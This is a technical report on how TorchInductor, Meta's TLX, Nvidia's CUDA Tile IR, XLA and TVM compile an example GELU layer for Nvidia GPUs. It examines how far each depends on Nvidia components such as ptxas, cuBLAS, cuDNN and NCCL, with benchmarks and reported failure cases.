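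In its default mode, TorchInductor gives the example layer's multiplication to ATen, PyTorch's library of built-in operations, which calls cuBLAS. It generates a Triton kernel for the bias and GELU. With *autotuning* on, it can also fill in Triton templates for the multiplication, time them against ATen and keep the fastest. A template can include the bias and GELU, which avoids writing the multiplication's result to memory and reading it back. Users can print the generated code with the setting `TORCH_LOGS=output_code`, as a reply in *How can I dump the prims IR, triton code, and ptx code* explains.

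TorchInductor can also affect which assembler Triton uses. In Debian's copy of its source file *compile_tasks.py*, a function sets `TRITON_PTXAS_PATH` unless the user has already done so. Someone who only calls `torch.compile` may therefore depend on a particular copy of ptxas without knowing that the program exists.

### TLX: more control in open code

Triton's automatic choices do not always make the best use of a new chip. Meta's Triton Language Extensions (TLX) let programmers make some of these choices themselves. They can reserve buffers in shared memory, start loads in the background, and decide when the kernel should wait for them. *TLX* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the system as a compiler for large production environments. Its abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *HW native GPU compiler for large scale ML production systems*, reports that TLX kernels already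 run in large-scale training and inference.

Meta at first kept TLX in a fork, its own modified version of Triton. PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra* explains that the main version, which OpenAI maintains, could not accommodate all of Meta's feature requests, optimisations and urgent fixes. Triton 3.7 made the fork less necessary with a plugin system. According to PyTorch's *Triton Plugin Extensions*, a plugin can add, replace or disable compiler passes at every level from Triton IR to PTX without requiring Triton to be rebuilt.

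In PyTorch's tests of six large 16-bit matrix multiplications on an H100, a TLX kernel ranged from 0.9 percent slower than cuBLAS to 3.7 percent faster. One of the six, with dimensions 8,192 × 16,384 × 8,192, has exactly twice the arithmetic of the example layer. cuBLAS ran it at 565 trillion operations per second and TLX at 576 trillion. At those rates, the example layer's multiplication would take 1.95 milliseconds with cuBLAS and 1.91 with TLX. These results do not show that TLX can replace cuBLAS everywhere, because TLX's promoters chose and measured the shapes, and the H100 figures do not cover small multiplications.

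TLX has a larger advantage when a programmer can fuse other steps into the matrix multiplication. The PyTorch team also tested a longer computation, in which five matrix multiplications feed a sixth, batched one, along with normalisation and other steps. It took 19.2 milliseconds with `torch.compile` and cuBLAS, and 12.0 milliseconds with TLX and more fusion. Programmers can add such steps to a Triton kernel because they can edit its source, whereas cuBLAS offers only the combinations Nvidia has built in.

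TorchTLX, which its developers described on 1 December 2026, brings these kernels to users of `torch.compile`. It adds TLX templates to TorchInductor, which can time them against ATen and ordinary Triton. Shi and colleagues report speedups of up to 1.2 times from templates for specific architectures and up to 1.5 times from additional fusion. Users need to install the plugin or Meta's fork, but don't have to change their models.

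TLX makes Triton less dependent on cuBLAS for speed, at least for large matrix multiplications on the H100, but Triton still needs ptxas, Nvidia's assembler, to produce a working kernel. PyTorch checked that the plugin and the fork generate identical PTX, which ptxas must still assemble. On Hopper, TLX also relies on the matrix instruction that requires `sm_90a`, so kernels built around it do not carry over to Blackwell.

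### CUDA Tile IR: more decisions in Nvidia's compiler

Nvidia is developing a new Triton backend that moves more of the work of producing fast kernels into closed code. *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* (January 2026) describes the backend, which generates CUDA Tile IR, Nvidia's tile-based alternative to PTX.

Triton normally divides every tile among threads before it generates PTX, but with the new backend it leaves the tiles whole. For the example layer, Triton would pass on `acc` as a single 256 × 128 object, and Nvidia's compiler would distribute it over the chip.

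| Decision | With the PTX backend | With the Tile IR backend |
|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes and fusion | Kernel's author | Kernel's author |
| Dividing tiles among threads | Triton | Nvidia's compiler |
| Use of shared memory | Triton | Nvidia's compiler |
| Translation into instructions for one thread | Triton and LLVM | Nvidia's compiler |
| Physical registers, scheduling and encoding | ptxas | Nvidia's compiler |

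A program that launches an ordinary kernel specifies the number of threads per block and any additional shared memory. Neither setting affects a Tile IR kernel, so the program must specify one thread per block and zero additional shared memory, as Nvidia's sample code does.

The sample comes from Nvidia's *CUDA Tile IR*, a repository under an open-source licence. It contains the operation definitions, code for reading and writing the binary format, a Python interface and conformance tests. It does not contain the compiler that produces SASS, which developers get either as tileiras, a program in the CUDA toolkit, or as part of the driver. Nvidia accepts bug reports for the repository but no outside contributions.

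The published part would help someone write an independent compiler for Tile IR, since the operations have a specification and the tests could catch mistakes. But that person would have to reimplement everything tileiras does, including dividing tiles among threads. Someone who replaces only ptxas can leave that work to Triton.

In return, Nvidia promises that tile code will be compatible with future GPU architectures, so kernel authors would have less to rewrite for each generation. With TLX, they have to do more of that work themselves, but the results stay in code they can read and change.

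At the time of Nvidia's announcement, the Triton backend was an early-stage "incubator" project in a separate repository of the Triton organisation. Users had to build it from source and needed CUDA 13.1 and a Blackwell GPU. It did not support all of Triton's operations and was slow on kernels that compute a separate address for every number they load, as the example kernel does with `x_ptrs` and `w_ptrs`. For such kernels, Nvidia advised programmers to describe a tile's shape and position instead, or to go back to the PTX backend. Nvidia still planned to compare the speed of the two backends systematically.

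The release notes for Triton 3.7 do not mention a Tile IR backend, and PTX remains Triton's normal output on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia plans to let users choose between the two backends for each kernel. While the PTX backend remains in use, Triton's developers have a reason to maintain their own code for dividing up tiles, which an independent assembler could build on.

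## XLA: library calls, Triton and its own code generators

XLA starts from a whole network, so unlike Triton it has to divide the work into kernels itself. For each part of the network, it can generate a kernel or call one from Nvidia's libraries.

XLA began inside TensorFlow, a Google machine-learning framework. It now belongs to OpenXLA, an open-source project that several hardware and software companies develop together. Nvidia is one of them, so the main version of XLA includes support for its GPUs.

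### The example layer as an HLO graph

In JAX, the example layer is one line of Python, `jax.nn.gelu(x @ w + b)`. JAX records the operations in StableHLO, a format for passing such graphs from frameworks to compilers. XLA converts them into HLO (short for "high-level operations"), its own intermediate representation. Without some details, the multiplication and the bias look like this:

```
x  = bf16[8192,4096]{1,0}   parameter(0)
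w  = bf16[4096,16384]{1,0}  parameter(1)
b  = bf16[16384]{0}         parameter(2)
xw = bf16[8192,16384]{1,0}  dot(x, w)
bb = bf16[8192,16384]{1,0}  broadcast(b)
z  = bf16[8192,16384]{1,0}  add(xw, bb)
```

Here `bf16` is a 16-bit number format, the square brackets hold the dimensions, and `dot` is the matrix multiplication. GELU adds nine more arithmetic operations, because JAX by default replaces the exact function with an approximation:

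$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,x\left(1 + \tanh\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\left(x + 0.044715\,x^3\right)\right)\right)$$

This graph doesn't refer to threads, tiles or registers. XLA optimises it in a series of passes, which OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* lists in order. The first passes divide the work among GPUs if there are several, simplify the graph, and reorganise the *collectives*, operations in which GPUs exchange data. These passes are open source and rewrite one graph into another. Users can save the graph before and after optimisation with the flag `--xla_dump_to`.

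### How the libraries affect data layout

The numbers in curly brackets give the array's memory layout by listing its dimensions in order, starting with the one along which neighbouring elements are adjacent in memory. For `x`, `{1,0}` means that the matrix is stored row by row, and `{0,1}` would mean column by column.

XLA chooses layouts that require as little rearranging as possible. It starts from fixed requirements; OpenXLA cites cuDNN and cuBLAS, which expect consecutive dimensions. XLA then carries the layouts down through the graph and back up. Where two operations need different layouts for the same array, it inserts a copy. Copying X in the example layer would read 67 megabytes and write another 67.

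XLA assigns memory layouts before it chooses between a library and Triton for the multiplication. The libraries' requirements can therefore influence the layout even when a Triton kernel does the multiplication. Developers could change this because the layout pass is open source, but a version of XLA without the libraries might work best with different layouts.

### Three routes to GPU code

XLA can replace an operation with a library call, generate a kernel through Triton, or use its own code generators, called *emitters*. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters* describes all three.

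To use a library, XLA searches the graph for patterns that the library can compute. An older version of XLA's call format, indexed on Go's documentation site pkg.go.dev, has a field for the *epilogue*, the work that the library does on the result of a multiplication before returning it. Its values include a bias, GELU, and both together, so a single call can compute the whole example layer. XLA uses cuDNN for convolutions and can use it for attention.

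XLA can also match parts of the graph to handwritten kernels that use CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source C++ templates for matrix multiplication. A copy of OpenXLA's option definitions from January 2025 or earlier includes an option for this.

When XLA uses Triton, it divides a group of fused operations into tiles and passes them to Triton's compiler, so nobody has to write a Triton kernel in Python. JAX users can write kernels by hand in Pallas, JAX's kernel language, which can also use Triton. Nvidia's JAX package has compiled Pallas kernels to PTX by default since *JAX Release 26.06*.

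XLA generates the remaining code with its own seven emitters, choosing one for each fused group according to the group's most important operation. Transposes and sums, for example, have their own emitters because they need threads to exchange data. Groups without such an operation go to the loop emitter, which computes each output value separately.

OpenXLA uses GELU as its example for the loop emitter. The emitter gives each thread four neighbouring numbers and puts 128 threads in a block, so a block covers 512 numbers. At 512 numbers per block, the example layer's 134 million outputs would take 262,144 blocks. XLA then combines each thread's four loads into one, unrolls the loop and converts the result into LLVM IR.

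In that LLVM IR, the hyperbolic tangent is a call to `__nv_tanhf`, a function in Nvidia's libdevice. LLVM turns the rest into PTX, as it does for Triton's kernels. So even on the route where XLA generates the most code itself, it still uses a mathematical function from Nvidia and needs a translator from PTX to machine code.

### Autotuning chooses by timing

XLA often chooses between these routes by autotuning, which means timing several candidates on the GPU during compilation. According to Nvidia's *JAX Release 26.05*, the candidates for matrix multiplication now come from Triton, cuDNN and cuBLASLt, a more flexible version of cuBLAS that has replaced the original for this purpose. XLA also compares tile sizes for Triton kernels and algorithms within the libraries.

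The fastest multiplication does not always give the fastest layer. At the V100's peak rates, a separate kernel for the bias and GELU adds about 7 percent to the time. On that GPU, a Triton kernel that includes both steps could take 5 percent longer on the multiplication and still finish sooner than a library call followed by the separate kernel. It would be less likely to outperform a library call with a GELU epilogue.

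XLA also checks candidates for correctness, and OpenXLA's option definitions describe several levels of checking for matrix multiplications and convolutions. At the default level, XLA fills the output memory with random numbers before each trial, checks the results, and pads each buffer to catch reads or writes outside the allotted memory. These checks give users some protection against errors in closed library kernels, but they cover only the shapes and data in the trial.

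Autotuning makes heavy use of Nvidia's assembler. The assembler has to turn each generated kernel into machine code before XLA can time it, so trying twenty tile sizes means assembling twenty kernels. XLA can also discard candidates that spill registers, and it needs the assembler to do so.

Tuning can take a long time when there are many fused groups. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* explains how to save the results with `--xla_gpu_per_fusion_autotune_cache_dir` and reuse them for other models. For tests, OpenXLA advises using saved results only on the type of GPU that produced them. A new version of XLA may also fuse operations differently, which makes the saved results obsolete. The same JAX program may therefore use cuBLASLt on one GPU and Triton on another, so nobody can tell from its source code how much its speed depends on Nvidia's libraries.

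### The finished program as a list of thunks

After choosing the kernels, XLA orders the operations and assigns each array a place in memory, aiming to limit peak memory use and let GPUs exchange data while they compute. It can plan this overlap using estimates of how long each exchange takes. The H100 defaults in Nvidia's *Tips for High-Performance LLMs with JAX and XLA* include 45 microseconds for launching an operation in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. So even this open part of XLA includes assumptions about how that library behaves.

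XLA then converts the ordered graph into a sequence of *thunks*, each a self-contained piece of work such as launching one kernel or calling one library function. The executable contains this sequence, the compiled GPU code and the memory plan. To run it, XLA allocates the memory and executes the thunks in order.

| Thunk | Use in the example layer | Nvidia software it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel launch | A Triton multiplication, or the bias and GELU from the loop emitter | A PTX translator beforehand, then libcuda |
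| Library call | The multiplication, possibly with bias and GELU | cuBLASLt or cuDNN, and libcuda |
| Collective | Adding up weight gradients from several GPUs | NCCL and libcuda |
| Recorded command buffer | Repeating a series of launches | CUDA Graphs, a function of libcuda, and whatever the recorded thunks need |

There are other thunks, for example for loops and conditions. A single training step can mix all of these kinds.

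Running the layer on several GPUs requires collectives. If eight GPUs each process a share of the tokens, each computes its own gradient for W, which takes up 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. The GPUs have to add up the eight gradients before updating the weights. XLA schedules this exchange and can combine it with others, and NCCL moves and adds the data. Nvidia's outline of the JAX stack also lists NVSHMEM, a library for communication that the GPU starts.

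A command buffer saves work on the CPU. XLA looks for neighbouring thunks that it can record together and replaces them with a single thunk. On the first run, this thunk records their commands as a CUDA graph. On later runs, it replays the whole graph with one command. This helps most when a network has many short kernels. The example layer's multiplication takes about two milliseconds on an H100, so launching it separately would add little to the running time.

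XLA records command buffers by default, and users can choose which kinds of work to include with `--xla_gpu_enable_command_buffer`. For the B200, a Blackwell GPU, Nvidia recommends recording only generated kernels and custom calls. Setting the flag to an empty value turns recording off, and the CPU then has to launch each piece of work separately.

### From PTX to machine code

According to OpenXLA's overview, the GPU code in an XLA executable is PTX, but XLA normally does not rely on the driver to translate it into machine code. OpenXLA's option definitions show four ways to do this translation, which correspond to the four forms of Nvidia's translator described earlier.

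By default, XLA runs ptxas as a separate program at its highest optimisation level. When users install CUDA themselves, JAX searches the system's program path for ptxas and nvlink, an Nvidia program that joins separately compiled pieces of GPU code. XLA may need nvlink because it can split a large module into parts and compile them in parallel.

Two further options replace the separate program with a library, either Nvidia's PTX compiler library or nvJitLink. The latter accepts PTX and produces a linked cubin, according to Nvidia's *nvJitLink*. According to a packaging recipe in ORNL's repository, JAX's CUDA plugin looks for ptxas at run time. The recipe also puts nvJitLink and libcuda on the plugin's library path.

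The fourth way is to let the driver compile the PTX. XLA's developers treat this as a last resort. They warn in a comment in the option definitions that the driver's compiler can use more memory or have bugs, and they put "unsafe" in the name of the option that allows driver compilation when ptxas is missing.

User reports show what happens when these components are missing or do not match:

| Problem | Reported result |
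|---|---|
| ptxas missing | XLA stopped with a fatal error |
| ptxas too old for the GPU | XLA announced a switch to the driver, but the operation failed |
| PTX unsuitable for the driver | The kernel failed at launch |
| libdevice missing | XLA warned that programs using its functions may fail |

In the first report, posted in 2022 in the Google forum thread *Can't find libdevice directory*, XLA could not start ptxas and aborted the program. At about that time, XLA's use of ptxas also depended on the operating system. An old TensorFlow source file in Android's code repository supports running ptxas only on systems other than Windows, where it returns an error.

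*Compile error with ptxas too old on latest version* describes a problem that a DGX Spark owner had in December 2025, similar to the one Triton users had with that machine. The owner was training a TensorFlow model in an Nvidia software container with CUDA 12.8. The operation failed, and the reason given was XLA's message that ptxas was too old and that XLA was "Falling back to the driver to compile", so in this case at least, the fallback did not prevent the failure.

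The driver's compiler can't translate all PTX. *Trying to get EXLA working on Jetson Orin AGX box with CUDA* describes a case in which someone using XLA from the Elixir language on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, got the message that the PTX came from an "unsupported toolchain". This usually means the software that generated the PTX is newer than the driver. A user who relies on the driver for translation may therefore have to update the driver along with XLA.

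A missing libdevice causes narrower problems. In Arch Linux's *Compiler problem*, from February 2025, XLA searched seven directories without finding the library and warned that programs using its functions might fail. The user fixed this by giving XLA the path to the CUDA installation. Without libdevice, XLA could still compile a kernel that only adds the bias, but not the GELU code that the loop emitter generates for the example layer.

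### What fails and what only slows down

JAX users set XLA's options through the environment variable `XLA_FLAGS`, preferably before they import JAX, according to JAX's *XLA compiler flags*. Several options each switch off one route to GPU code, which helps to show whether XLA needs that route to work at all or only to produce faster code.

| Nvidia component | XLA without it | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
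| libcuda | Cannot run anything on the GPU | Functional |
| PTX translator, in any of its four forms | Cannot run the kernels it generates | Functional |
| libdevice | Cannot compile kernels that use its functions | Functional for those kernels |
| NCCL | Runs on one GPU, but JAX requires it for several | Functional for multi-GPU work |
| cuBLAS and cuBLASLt | Can use Triton for the multiplications that it supports | Performance for those multiplications |
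| cuDNN for attention | Can run attention as separate operations | Performance |
| cuDNN for convolutions | May have no practical alternative | Possibly functional |
| CUDA Graphs | Launches each piece of work separately | Performance |

For matrix multiplication, users can switch off either Triton or the libraries. Setting OpenXLA's flag `xla_gpu_enable_triton_gemm` to false removes Triton and leaves the libraries. The older option definitions also describe a pair of settings that create Triton kernels for all supported multiplications and prevent XLA from falling back to cuBLAS. XLA has its own code for small matrices too, and another option sets the size below which it considers neither cuBLAS nor Triton.

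How much speed is lost by giving up cuBLAS depends on the kernel. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes an AI agent that optimises GPU kernels, puts Triton's usual speed at 80 to 95 percent of cuBLAS's. Applying that range to PyTorch's H100 figures would raise the time for the example layer's multiplication from 1.95 milliseconds to between 2.05 and 2.44.

XLA also has broader switches. The flag `--xla_disable_hlo_passes` turns off chosen passes, which can include those that insert library calls. Nvidia suggests it for debugging, but OpenXLA warns that XLA needs some passes to produce correct programs. A December 2024 index on pkg.go.dev lists an experimental option to disable binary libraries. Judging by its name, it would exclude closed libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN together, but XLA would still need an assembler and a driver.

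Attention can run without cuDNN's combined kernel. The flag `--xla_gpu_enable_cudnn_fmha` controls whether XLA searches the graph for attention and replaces it with a cuDNN call, and Nvidia's guide sets it to false. The guide also describes a case on Blackwell in which cuDNN's attention did not support one way of masking tokens, so MaxText, a program for training language models with JAX, used separate operations. Training still ran, though Nvidia warned that this might be slower.

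Convolutions are harder to classify. XLA's options let users exclude particular cuDNN algorithms or force a data layout, but the December 2024 index lists none that sends convolutions to Triton. Without cuDNN, an image network might fail or fall back to a very slow loop. Most large language models would be barely affected, because they consist mainly of matrix multiplications and attention.

JAX's standard installation makes little use of this flexibility. Its developers strongly recommend installing CUDA and cuDNN together as ready-built packages, and JAX reports an error if the installed libraries are too old. The installation guide lists NCCL as optional for work on a single GPU but specifies cuDNN 9.8 or newer, even though a program containing only the example layer could run without calling cuDNN.

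## TVM: generated CUDA source and optional vendor libraries

TVM, an Apache Software Foundation project, compiles whole networks, as XLA does, but it generates its own kernels unless the user enables an Nvidia library. By default it produces CUDA C++ source, one stage earlier than the PTX that Triton and XLA produce, so it leaves more of the compilation to Nvidia's compilers.

### The example layer as CUDA source

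TVM represents a network in Relax, its high-level IR. It then fuses operations and converts them into TIR, a lower-level IR made of loops over arrays. According to Apache TVM's *Code Generation*, TVM next separates the host code, which runs on the CPU and launches the kernel, from the device code, which becomes the kernel. Each type of chip has its own device-code generator, and the one for Nvidia GPUs writes CUDA C++.

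Simplified to 32-bit numbers and one output per thread, the source for the example layer would look like this:

```cuda
extern "C" __global__ void __launch_bounds__(256)
linear_gelu_kernel(float* X, float* W, float* b, float* Y) {
  int i = blockIdx.x * 256 + threadIdx.x;
  int row = i / 16384, col = i % 16384;
  float acc = 0.0f;
  for (int k = 0; k < 4096; ++k)
    acc = acc + X[row * 4096 + k] * W[k * 16384 + col];
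  float z = acc + b[col];
  Y[i] = 0.5f * z * (1.0f + erff(z * 0.70710678f));
}
```

This version would be correct but very slow. Each thread reads 8,192 numbers per output, although the chip's caches would serve many of the repeated reads. A kernel that computes a 256 × 128 tile at a time needs to read only 48 numbers per output. TVM therefore rearranges the loops before it writes the source. It chooses the tile sizes, divides the work among threads and decides what to put in shared memory, all in open-source code.

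The generated CUDA source still relies on Nvidia's headers. The code generator in Apache TVM's *codegen_cuda.cc* adds `cuda_fp16.h` when a kernel uses 16-bit numbers. It can use the tensor cores through matrix types in another Nvidia header, `mma.h`, and also inserts some PTX into the C++.

### What NVRTC takes over

TVM passes the CUDA source it generates to NVRTC, which returns a cubin. Users can instead choose nvcc, which produces a fatbinary (Apache TVM, *Compiling and inspecting*). NVRTC lets a program compile kernels without starting nvcc as a separate process (NVIDIA, *nvrtc*).

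For the example layer, NVRTC parses the C++, supplies the code for the error function `erff`, optimises the result and translates it to SASS. Triton leaves only the last of these steps to Nvidia's compiler, though it takes the error function from libdevice. TVM also passes options to ptxas, including a default setting for register use, and turns on fast math, which lets Nvidia's compiler use faster but less accurate arithmetic.

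NVRTC became the default only recently. When TVM's developers added it as an alternative to nvcc, they published compilation times for 13 small test kernels. Each kernel took 213 to 343 milliseconds to compile with nvcc and 21 to 51 milliseconds with NVRTC.

TVM's Python package does not install Nvidia's toolkit, whereas Triton's includes ptxas. According to Apache TVM's *Installation*, users need a TVM build with CUDA enabled, Nvidia's driver and a compatible toolkit to run the CUDA examples. They can therefore update Nvidia's compiler separately from TVM, but must still wait for Nvidia to support a new chip. NVRTC's documentation lists targets from compute capability 7.5 to 12.1.

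TVM's developers chose to generate source code for two reasons. It is portable, because generators for CUDA, OpenCL, Apple's Metal and WebGPU can share most of their code, and it leaves device-specific GPU optimisation to the vendor's compiler. The developers consider LLVM's output better, but mainly recommend LLVM for CPUs, where TVM controls the whole compilation.

TVM generates CUDA source by default, but users can instead choose its `nvptx` target, which uses LLVM to generate PTX, as Triton and XLA do. This avoids Nvidia's C++ compiler, though both routes still need Nvidia's translator from PTX to SASS.

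TVM can export a network as a library that contains the cubins. This library runs without TVM or any GPU compiler, but it still needs libcuda. A company that lost access to NVRTC could keep using such a library on the GPUs it was built for.

### Sending the layer to a library

Bring Your Own Codegen (BYOC) lets TVM pass parts of a network to outside software. Apache TVM's *External Library Dispatch (BYOC)* explains how it works for cuBLAS, CUTLASS and cuDNN.

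The process starts with a register of patterns that each library can compute. One is `cublas.matmul_bias_relu`, a matrix multiplication followed by adding a bias and applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each pattern has a check function. For cuBLAS, this function verifies that the library supports the number format and the shapes, and it rejects a match if another part of the network uses an intermediate result, because a fused call returns only the final one.

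That last condition can matter in training. The backward pass requires GELU's input, so if the training graph reuses that input, a pattern that includes GELU fails the check. TVM could still send the multiplication and bias addition to cuBLAS. In inference, nothing else uses GELU's input.

A pass called `FuseOpsByPattern` then searches the network for matches. It wraps each one in a function labelled with the library and the pattern. If several patterns fit, the one registered last takes priority.

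Next, `RunCodegen` calls the code generator for the chosen library. The cuBLAS generator produces a JSON description of the operations and no GPU code. For CUTLASS, a compiler has to build the kernels from the library's templates in advance.

At run time, a TVM module reads the JSON description and makes the corresponding cuBLAS calls. Operations that matched no pattern run as TVM's own kernels in the same program.

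Apache TVM's tutorial *Customize Optimization* compiles a network of two linear layers with a single cuBLAS pattern enabled, for a matrix multiplication with bias and ReLU. The first layer matches this pattern, so TVM replaces it with one library call. The second layer has neither a bias nor a ReLU, so TVM generates a kernel for it.

What happens to the example layer depends in the same way on the patterns that the user enables:

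| Enabled pattern | Multiplication | Bias | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | TVM | TVM | TVM |
| Multiplication and bias | cuBLAS | cuBLAS | TVM, in a separate kernel |
| Multiplication, bias and GELU | cuBLAS | cuBLAS | cuBLAS |

The middle row gives up the benefit of fusing GELU.

The same mechanism works for TensorRT, Nvidia's library for running trained networks. In Apache TVM's *Bring Your Own Codegen*, TVM sends a convolution to TensorRT and checks the answer by also compiling the convolution for the CPU without any Nvidia library. For the CPU version, TVM converts the convolution into ordinary loops, as it does when preparing operations for its own GPU kernels. TVM should therefore be able to run convolutions on a GPU without cuDNN, though perhaps slowly, whereas it is unclear whether XLA can.

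### What tuning puts in place of the libraries

Nvidia's libraries are optional in TVM because TVM can express an operation as loops and then look for a fast arrangement of those loops, called a *schedule*. Nvidia's engineers have already done this work for the operations in cuBLAS. TVM has to choose schedules for each network, and it offers automatic search and fixed rules for doing so.

The search, called MetaSchedule, treats each fused kernel as a separate task. In Apache TVM's *meta schedule*, for example, a multiplication with bias and ReLU is one task named `fused_matmul_add_relu`. According to Apache TVM's *MetaSchedule*, the search generates candidate schedules for a task and selects the promising ones with a cost model, which predicts their speed. It then compiles these and times them on the GPU. The measurements go into a database and improve the cost model's next predictions. The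 search repeats this cycle until it has used its budget of trials, which is 2,000 in the tutorial with two linear layers.

This makes TVM less dependent on cuBLAS and increases the amount of code Nvidia's compiler has to process. At the median times in TVM's NVRTC test, compiling 2,000 kernels one after another would take about seven minutes with nvcc and 50 seconds with NVRTC. Large matrix kernels would probably take longer to compile than the small test kernels, and each candidate also has to run. According to TVM's documentation, the whole search takes minutes to hours.

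DLight, the rule-based alternative, finishes in seconds. It applies the first rule that fits from an ordered list, which ends with a general rule for everything else. Apache TVM's *DLight* documentation shows the schedule for a layer with one input row, 768 inputs and 768 outputs. It uses 48 blocks of 256 threads, and each block computes 16 outputs. Sixteen threads share the work on each output. Each thread adds up 48 products, and the kernel then combines the 16 partial sums and applies the bias and ReLU. The documentation describes DLight's performance as excellent for the matrix operations common in language models and fair for other code, but gives no measurements.

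Experts can also write kernels themselves in TIRx, a language the project released in June 2026. Apache TVM's *Overview* presents it as the next generation of TVM's kernel compiler. A TIRx programmer controls threads, memory and synchronisation directly and can use a new chip's instructions before TVM supports them automatically. For recurring steps such as copying a tile, the compiler selects the instructions. Search and tuning are optional.

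The output is again CUDA C++ with some PTX. *TIRx Lowering Pipeline*, by MLC, a group that develops and teaches machine-learning compilers, describes the 19 steps TVM takes to compile a kernel that doubles 1,024 numbers. The result is a CPU launcher and a two-line CUDA function.

Apache TVM (2026) reported that a hand-written TIRx kernel on a B200 multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in the example layer's number format at 1,517 trillion operations per second. That was 96 percent of the speed of the fastest library tested. The example layer's multiplication has the same amount of arithmetic, so it would take about 0.72 milliseconds at that rate. The result is good evidence that TVM's compiler can produce fast code for Nvidia's newest generation of chips, but it doesn't show that MetaSchedule or DLight would find an equally fast kernel without an expert.

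### Vulkan and OpenCL

TVM can also target Nvidia GPUs without CUDA. It has code generators for OpenCL and Vulkan, which are open standards for programming GPUs from many manufacturers.

| TVM target | What TVM generates | What translates it for an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| `cuda` | CUDA C++ | NVRTC or nvcc |
| `nvptx` | PTX | A PTX translator, such as the one in Nvidia's driver |
| `opencl` | OpenCL C, a language similar to C | The compiler in the graphics driver |
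| `vulkan` | SPIR-V, a binary intermediate format | The compiler in the graphics driver |

TVM's OpenCL and Vulkan targets don't require NVRTC or the CUDA toolkit. However, they produce OpenCL C and SPIR-V, which the GPU driver must compile to machine code. In Nvidia's own driver, that compiler is closed Nvidia software too. The main advantage of these targets is that their output is in a standard format, which an independent driver could also accept.

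Speed is a greater concern, because TVM's CUDA generator uses tensor cores through Nvidia's header files and PTX instructions, which OpenCL C and SPIR-V cannot use. The code-generation guide describes no tensor-core support for either target. If a kernel has to use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead, the example layer will run much more slowly, because it is almost entirely matrix multiplication.

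The project still maintains both targets, and its installation guide lists a runtime for each. Vulkan has received mostly small improvements. Apache TVM's *TVM Monthly* (2025) lists new trigonometric and hyperbolic functions for Vulkan, and the highlights of version 0.25.0, which the GitHub user MasterJH5574 posted for a vote, include a fix for its barriers. That version also added support for cooperative tensors, which let threads share a matrix calculation, but only for Apple's Metal.

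Recent OpenCL work has concentrated on phones. The notes for version 0.23.0 list a new way of storing data for Adreno, Qualcomm's mobile GPUs, and a fix for OpenCL on other manufacturers' devices. For version 0.24.0, Apache TVM reported that developers had revived and consolidated the Adreno features. None of these notes suggests that anyone is preparing either target for training on data-centre GPUs.

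### Training and inference

TVM's current documentation is mainly about inference. Its BYOC tutorial says that "in practice you start from a trained model". Its example puts a PyTorch network into evaluation mode, turns off gradient calculation and imports it into TVM. With TensorRT, TVM also fixes the weights as constants, which suits a finished network but not one whose weights change after every training step. The highlights of version 0.25.0 include many improvements to importing models from PyTorch and other formats, but no training feature.

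A list of highlights may leave out training even if TVM can do it. TVM can compile the matrix multiplications of the backward pass like any others, but a training system also has to derive the backward pass, update the weights and coordinate many GPUs. PyTorch and JAX users already have established tools for this.

TVM therefore matters less than Triton or XLA in determining who could train a large model without Nvidia's software. It matters more for inference, where a developer can already leave out cuBLAS and cuDNN and ship a compiled network that needs only the driver and a small runtime. TIRx could give TVM a larger role in training. Its compiled kernels accept PyTorch's arrays directly, so a training program could use individual kernels without moving to TVM. TIRx's published benchmarks cover matrix multiplication, which training also needs, but for attention they count only the arithmetic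 of the forward pass.

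## What the vendor libraries contribute to training

A training step runs the network forward and backward, then updates the weights. If the compiler had to generate every kernel in the step, the slowdown would depend on how much of the step Nvidia's libraries now handle and how close the generated kernels come to theirs in speed.

### The work in one training step

For the example layer, let Z = XW + b be the input to GELU, and let G hold the gradient for Z, meaning how much the training error L changes with each number in Z. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications:

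$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = G W^{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{T} G$$

In training, a layer that multiplies its input X by weights W also needs two multiplications involving G, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The network passes GWᵀ back to the previous layer and uses XᵀG to update W. If X is 8,192 × 4,096 and W is 4,096 × 16,384, the three multiplications take about 3.3 trillion operations per step. Each output number is a sum of 4,096 products in the forward pass, 16,384 in GWᵀ and 8,192 in XᵀG, so a replacement for cuBLAS has to be fast on all three shapes.

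Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A fused attention kernel does two in the forward pass and five in the backward pass, where it recomputes intermediate results that would take too much memory to store. Normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers, and the optimiser's weight update do only a few operations per number, so their speed depends mainly on memory traffic.

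| Part of the step | Usual source on Nvidia GPUs | Open kernels that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications, forward and backward | cuBLAS | Triton, TLX, TIRx, CUTLASS |
| Attention, forward and backward | cuDNN or the open FlashAttention kernels | Triton, TLX |
| Normalisation | The framework or the ML compiler | Already open |
| Optimiser update | The framework or the ML compiler | Already open |
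| Communication across GPUs | NCCL | NCCL is itself open; TLX for some combined operations |

Compilers generate good code for normalisation and the optimiser update, so Nvidia's mathematics libraries matter mostly for matrix multiplication and attention. XLA and TVM can generate code for either operation or call a library.

CUTLASS falls somewhere between a library and a compiler, because developers can adapt its open-source templates to build their own kernels. PyTorch's compiler can time CUTLASS kernels against Triton and cuBLAS for each matrix multiplication. cuBLASLt sometimes runs a CUTLASS kernel, so part of what the closed library does is available as open source.

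### Ordinary Triton kernels against cuBLAS

Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, timed both in bf16, the example layer's number format. The researchers, who work at two US universities, had Triton choose among 18 configurations. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second:

| GPU | Shape (m × k × n) | cuBLAS | Triton | Triton's share of cuBLAS's speed |
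|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 533 | 525 | 98% |
| H100 NVL | 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 509 | 385 | 76% |
| H100 NVL | 4,096 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 523 | 478 | 91% |
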